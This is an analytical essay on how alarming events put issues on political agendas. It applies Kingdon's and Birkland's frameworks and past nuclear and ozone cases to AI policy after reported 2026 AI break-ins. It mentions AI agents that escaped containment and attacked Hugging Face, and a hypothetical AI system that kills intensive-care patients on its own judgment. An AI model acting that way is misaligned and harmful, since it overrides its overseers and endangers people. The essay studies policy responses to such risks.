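The best-known account of how governments come to act on an issue is the multiple streams framework, which the political scientist John Kingdon published in 1984. He built on an older model of organisations in which, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises it, problems, solutions and chances to decide often exist independently and combine unpredictably. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams:

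- the problem stream, made up of the issues competing for policymakers' attention
- the policy stream, made up of ideas and solutions that people inside and outside government have developed
- the political stream, which includes the public mood, elections and pressure from interest groups

An issue gets onto the agenda when the streams meet during a brief opportunity called a policy window. This usually takes a policy entrepreneur, someone who has spent years promoting a solution and can present it as the answer to the problem people are suddenly discussing.

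After a government notices a problem, attention often moves to another one before anyone can work out a solution from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). Solutions therefore have to be ready beforehand, and most policy windows close unused.

Kingdon also found that dramatic symbols have limited power by themselves. According to Mowl's student paper summarising Kingdon's book, symbols and policymakers' personal experiences mostly reinforced what policymakers already thought. Crises mattered more in transport policy than in health policy.

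Like Downs's issue-attention cycle, Kingdon's framework is easier to fit to past events than to use for prediction. Critics also complain that researchers use its terms loosely. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, but counted only 334 as applying it.

### Who is ready when a disaster happens

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful or alarming event that draws public and official attention to a problem. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He found that the effects of these events varied by field and depended on whether organised groups were ready to use them.

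After earthquakes, scientists and engineers could tell Congress what research and building standards they wanted. No comparable group pressed for hurricane policy in the period Birkland studied, so Congress talked mostly about relief for the victims. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, environmental groups were well organised and Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills since the 1970s. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. After nuclear accidents, organised opponents of nuclear power and an organised industry argued over what each accident meant.

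A focusing event doesn't have to do much damage. Birkland's later article, *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, counts events that reveal possible future harm as focusing events. That description fits the AI break-ins of 2026 well. The article also stresses that the same kind of event can have different effects at different times.

### Three nuclear accidents and a hole in the ozone layer

People who write about AI policy often cite four earlier alarms. They led to very different international agreements:

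| Event | Already in place | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | An American regulator that could change its own rules | No treaty, but voluntary safety reviews |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | An international agency with guidelines on warning and assistance | Two binding conventions within five months |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | A framework treaty, a decade of research and substitutes in development | Binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 |
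| Fukushima, 2011 | The same agency, and treaties on warning, assistance and safety | A voluntary action plan |

After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission criticised the American nuclear industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then strengthened its rules on operator training, emergency planning and control room design. The industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in December 1979. The regulator approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012. Some accounts blame the accident for this long halt, but utilities had already been cancelling orders because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

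Other governments studied the accident and revised their own procedures. They had little reason to negotiate a treaty, because almost no radiation escaped and the United States could correct the failures itself. In 1982, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, began offering safety reviews to countries that asked for them.

The Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident, and the outside world learned of it after workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation two days later. No country could solve this problem alone. On 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, countries adopted one convention requiring governments to report accidents that could affect other countries and another on helping each other in an emergency. The IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985,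 and the Soviet Union was a member. Without an agency that both sides in the Cold War accepted, agreeing where to meet might have taken months.

Governments agreed on these conventions quickly, partly because a country could sign both without changing how it built or ran a reactor. A treaty on reactor safety itself took until 1994, and it relies mainly on governments reviewing each other's reports.

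The ozone agreement required much more and took longer to prepare. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In March 1985 countries signed a general treaty on protecting the ozone layer, two months before British scientists published their discovery of a hole in it over Antarctica.

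Under the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed regulation for years but supported international limits from 1986. Substitutes were not yet on sale for most uses, but DuPont expected to develop them, and limits on CFCs would guarantee a market for them. In 1990 countries agreed to phase the gases out completely and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. The world has since eliminated about 98% of ozone-destroying substances.

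Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The decisive results came from research flights over Antarctica, which scientists announced two weeks after the signing. The ozone case is therefore closer to a response to a well-supported forecast, though people often cite it as a response to undeniable evidence.

Fukushima had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but the IAEA's members responded in September 2011 with a voluntary plan. Switzerland later proposed strengthening the 1994 safety treaty, but in 2015 the treaty's members settled for a declaration with no legal force. Most of the damage was inside Japan, and countries with many reactors did not want binding demands from outside. The conventions adopted after Chernobyl had also filled the most obvious gap in international law.

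Domestic law changed much more. Japan created a new nuclear regulator in 2012. Public concern had the most direct effect in Germany, which decided in June 2011 to close all its reactors by the end of 2022. Germany already had a large anti-nuclear movement and a 2002 phase-out law, which Angela Merkel's government had weakened only months before the accident. After mass protests and a heavy defeat in a state election, her government returned to the phase-out policy its opponents had prepared. This fits both Kingdon's and Birkland's accounts well.

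### What made agreement possible

The four cases suggest five conditions that help an alarming event lead to an international agreement: a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, an institution that can organise talks, an available remedy, and governments or companies that gain from agreeing. Chernobyl met all five for the narrow purpose of sharing warnings and assistance. Fukushima mostly lacked cross-border harm and governments or companies that stood to gain from an agreement, while the cause of the ozone hole was not yet proven.

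This is a useful checklist but a poor basis for prediction. Five conditions that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations, and four cases are too few to show which conditions matter. The cases are also famous ones that people chose because they already knew how each had turned out.

The COVID-19 pandemic is a reason for caution. It harmed every country, and the World Health Organization already existed to organise a response. Its members decided in December 2021 to negotiate an agreement on pandemics, but did not adopt one until May 2025. The United States did not take part, and the rules for sharing samples of dangerous pathogens were still unsettled. Governments disagreed about where the virus came from, and many put their own vaccine supply first.

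AI in 2026 met few of the five conditions. The cause of the Hugging Face break-in was clear enough for independent researchers to investigate, but a failure involving several companies' systems could be much harder to trace. Incidents so far had done little harm across borders. No international body had the IAEA's combination of technical staff and experience in drafting treaties. Nobody had a substitute for powerful AI, whereas DuPont could develop one for CFCs. Governments could require testing and audits, which would reveal some dangers but would not make a system safe.

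Interests also differed widely. IT之家's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026), a Chinese report on American reactions to warnings from Anthropic staff, says Donald Trump was worried about losing the AI race, not about extinction. A president with that view has little reason to seek an agreement that would slow both sides, unless he comes to think an uncontrolled system would be as dangerous as a rival's.

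### The dispute over warning shots

In AI safety writing, a warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger visible. Many people in the field expect governments to do little until one happens and a great deal afterwards. Some have said they hope for one, reasoning that politicians struggle to take an abstract danger seriously and that a real disaster would overcome both disbelief and industry lobbying, as Chernobyl overcame Soviet secrecy.

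Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks this is a callous fantasy. In her view, an event works as a warning only for people who already have a picture of the world in which it means something. They have to recognise quickly that it confirms the danger, and it has to point to something they should do.

Her main example is an AI system that kills thousands of intensive-care patients because it has concluded that their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. The news would arrive one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, and a victim's family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have lost interest, and some people might start debating end-of-life care instead.

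Elmore contrasts this with her own reaction to ChatGPT. She knew enough about linguistics and computing to have firm expectations about what machines could do, so seeing one hold a conversation changed her mind at once. Most users saw ChatGPT do the same and did not reach her conclusion. Elmore left her job and founded PauseAI US within months.

The climate evidence supports her view that the public needs a framework, since Californian wildfires increased support for climate measures mainly where people already accepted climate change. The Engagious focus groups are harder to reconcile with her view, because an account of the Hugging Face break-in worked better than executives' warnings. But the script also explained what the break-in meant, so participants got the framework along with the event. A few minutes of explanation may sometimes be enough, without years of public education.

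One reply to Elmore is that she attacks the crudest version of the idea. Someone can expect opportunities to come suddenly and still work hard before they do. They would also act a little differently from a campaigner who expects slow persuasion, for example by keeping draft laws ready and saving some credibility with officials for when they start listening. This is close to Kingdon's advice, and Elmore's own position leaves room for it.

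A warning that everybody understands could still produce a bad law. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. It gave the government surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years, and critics have complained that legislators hardly had time to read it. Kuran and Sunstein wanted to protect civil servants from sudden public demands for similar reasons. An AI disaster would help whoever already had a plan ready, which might be for a safety regime but might also be for a secret military programme to build more powerful systems before a rival does.

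There may also be no visible warning before a catastrophe. A system able to cause a large accident might be only slightly less capable than a system able to cause irreversible harm. Suppose that systems capable of catastrophe arrive one year after systems capable of serious but survivable accidents, and that these accidents happen at random about once every two years. The chance of no such accident during that year is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. Nobody knows the real figures, but anyone who plans to wait for a warning is assuming that the gap between the two kinds of system is long compared with the time between accidents.

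### When people become alarmed without an accident

A broader idea is the risk awareness moment, a point after which the people who matter for a decision are so concerned about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. The concern could come from any source, including a disaster, a book, a demonstration of a new AI ability or growing agreement among colleagues.

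Who needs to be alarmed depends on the measure. Company leaders would have to be alarmed before they agreed to limits among themselves, while national rules would require alarm in government and perhaps among voters. Either group could become alarmed before the other, or never become alarmed.

Even full awareness of the risk may not lead to action. The necessary measures could take too long to put in place, people who grasp how powerful AI could be may decide its benefits justify the danger, and governments that all want a safer outcome may not trust one another enough to agree.

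Some writers argue that politicians don't need a warning disaster to act on AI, because it threatens their own lives. They compare it to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had exploded one. The comparison shows that leaders can take an untested danger seriously, but the first governments to understand the danger of nuclear weapons raced to build them. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but they could not agree on how.

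The idea of a risk awareness moment is useful because it separates alarm from accidents, but it is hard to test because measures can be "possible" for a long time without anyone adopting them. If no measures follow a wave of concern, observers can disagree about whether the moment never took place or governments failed to use it.

### What governments did after ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was an early example of an event that caused alarm without being a disaster. In July 2023 leading American companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. That October President Joe Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In November, at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that recognised the possibility of catastrophic harm but imposed no obligations.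 Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute.

The European Union's AI Act was the binding law that lasted. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, so legislators could add rules for general-purpose models to an existing text. It came into force in August 2024. In the United States, Congress had no comparable bill near completion. Biden's executive order was binding, but a president could cancel it without a vote, and Trump did so in January 2025.

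Public concern does not explain these differences very well. Americans' concern about extinction from AI fell between Biden's order and its cancellation, but Trump had promised during his campaign to cancel it. Experts, company leaders and officials drove much of the activity in 2023. Their alarm was enough to produce declarations and new institutes, but the lasting law depended on a legislative process that had started earlier.

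### What governments did after the 2026 incidents

Within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who was already backing legislation to pause AI development, invited colleagues to a private briefing on 16 September. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) lists as speakers Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

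Members of Congress proposed many responses but had not agreed on one. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bipartisan bill requiring a "kill switch" that lets people stop an AI system. Sanders and Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bipartisan bill, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

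Separate Senate talks, led by Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were the most likely route to a law. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

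Provisions like that last one can divide people who want a safety bill. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders for mandatory standards and independent audits, but also asked them to preserve states' right to go further. California had passed a law in 2025 requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and supporters of regulation risked losing those requirements.

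Bipartisan Senate talks on an AI safety bill gained momentum and then stalled within three weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said the committee could consider a bill only after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

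In Kingdon's terms, the problem had reached the agenda, but the policy and political streams were not ready. Senators had drafts but no agreement, and Republican leaders showed little urgency. When Solender wrote on 11 September, the House had four working days left before the election, and many Democrats were already talking about 2027. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, still found time that month for a narrow bill on data centres. Growing local opposition to data centres may have helped, though narrow bills are also easier to write.

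The alarm did not persuade everyone in Congress either. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility. They still supported a special committee, partly because it would save their own staff from studying AI. If others thought the same way, support for the committee is a poor measure of how many legislators believed the warning.

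On 29 September Trump and the leaders of large AI companies signed a voluntary accord at a White House meeting. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. The companies promised internal controls, independent auditors and board committees to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). The accord leaves open whether these steps should later become law.

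The American nuclear industry also chose to police itself after Three Mile Island, and its inspection body gained a good reputation. But those inspectors worked alongside a government regulator that could fine a plant or shut it down. A company that broke the AI accord would risk only embarrassment unless some other law applied.

In October Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published another plan. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms from AI. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that she wanted the federal government to have a role in testing. Because the principles were written for Congress, they added to the available solutions but did not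 change what companies had to do.

Authorities that already had legal powers went further. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Since August, the EU's AI Act had allowed the European Commission to examine general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October, according to Euronews, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they tested and contained their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, so the Commission's powers may be narrower than they appear.

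| Response in 2026 | Kind | Apparent trigger | Position at last report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for action in Congress | Statements | Warnings from Anthropic staff | No obligations |
| Senate "duty of care" bill | Proposal | Talks under way when the warnings spread | Stalled by 29 September |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise | Americans' fears about AI | Signed, without penalties |
| Cantwell's framework | Proposal | Catastrophic risks and other harms | Published on 7 October |
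| California's suit against OpenAI | Legal action | The Hugging Face break-in | Filed on 16 November |
| European Commission's inquiries | Use of existing powers | Companies' disclosures about escaped agents | Formal investigations planned |

The accord is the response most clearly linked to public concern, and it is also among the weakest. The suit and the European inquiries could end in orders or fines, but officials seem to have acted mainly because of the incidents themselves, using existing laws. Public concern may still have influenced them, since California's attorney general is elected and a worried public may make any official more willing to take on a popular company.

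Public concern could still matter more for new legislation than for enforcement. Courts and regulators can act on a single incident years after news coverage ends, but a bill has to get through committees, votes in both chambers and a possible veto. The Democrats who wanted to return to AI in 2027 would therefore need voters to stay interested for months after the resignation that had alarmed them, or a bill that enough Republicans would support without public pressure.
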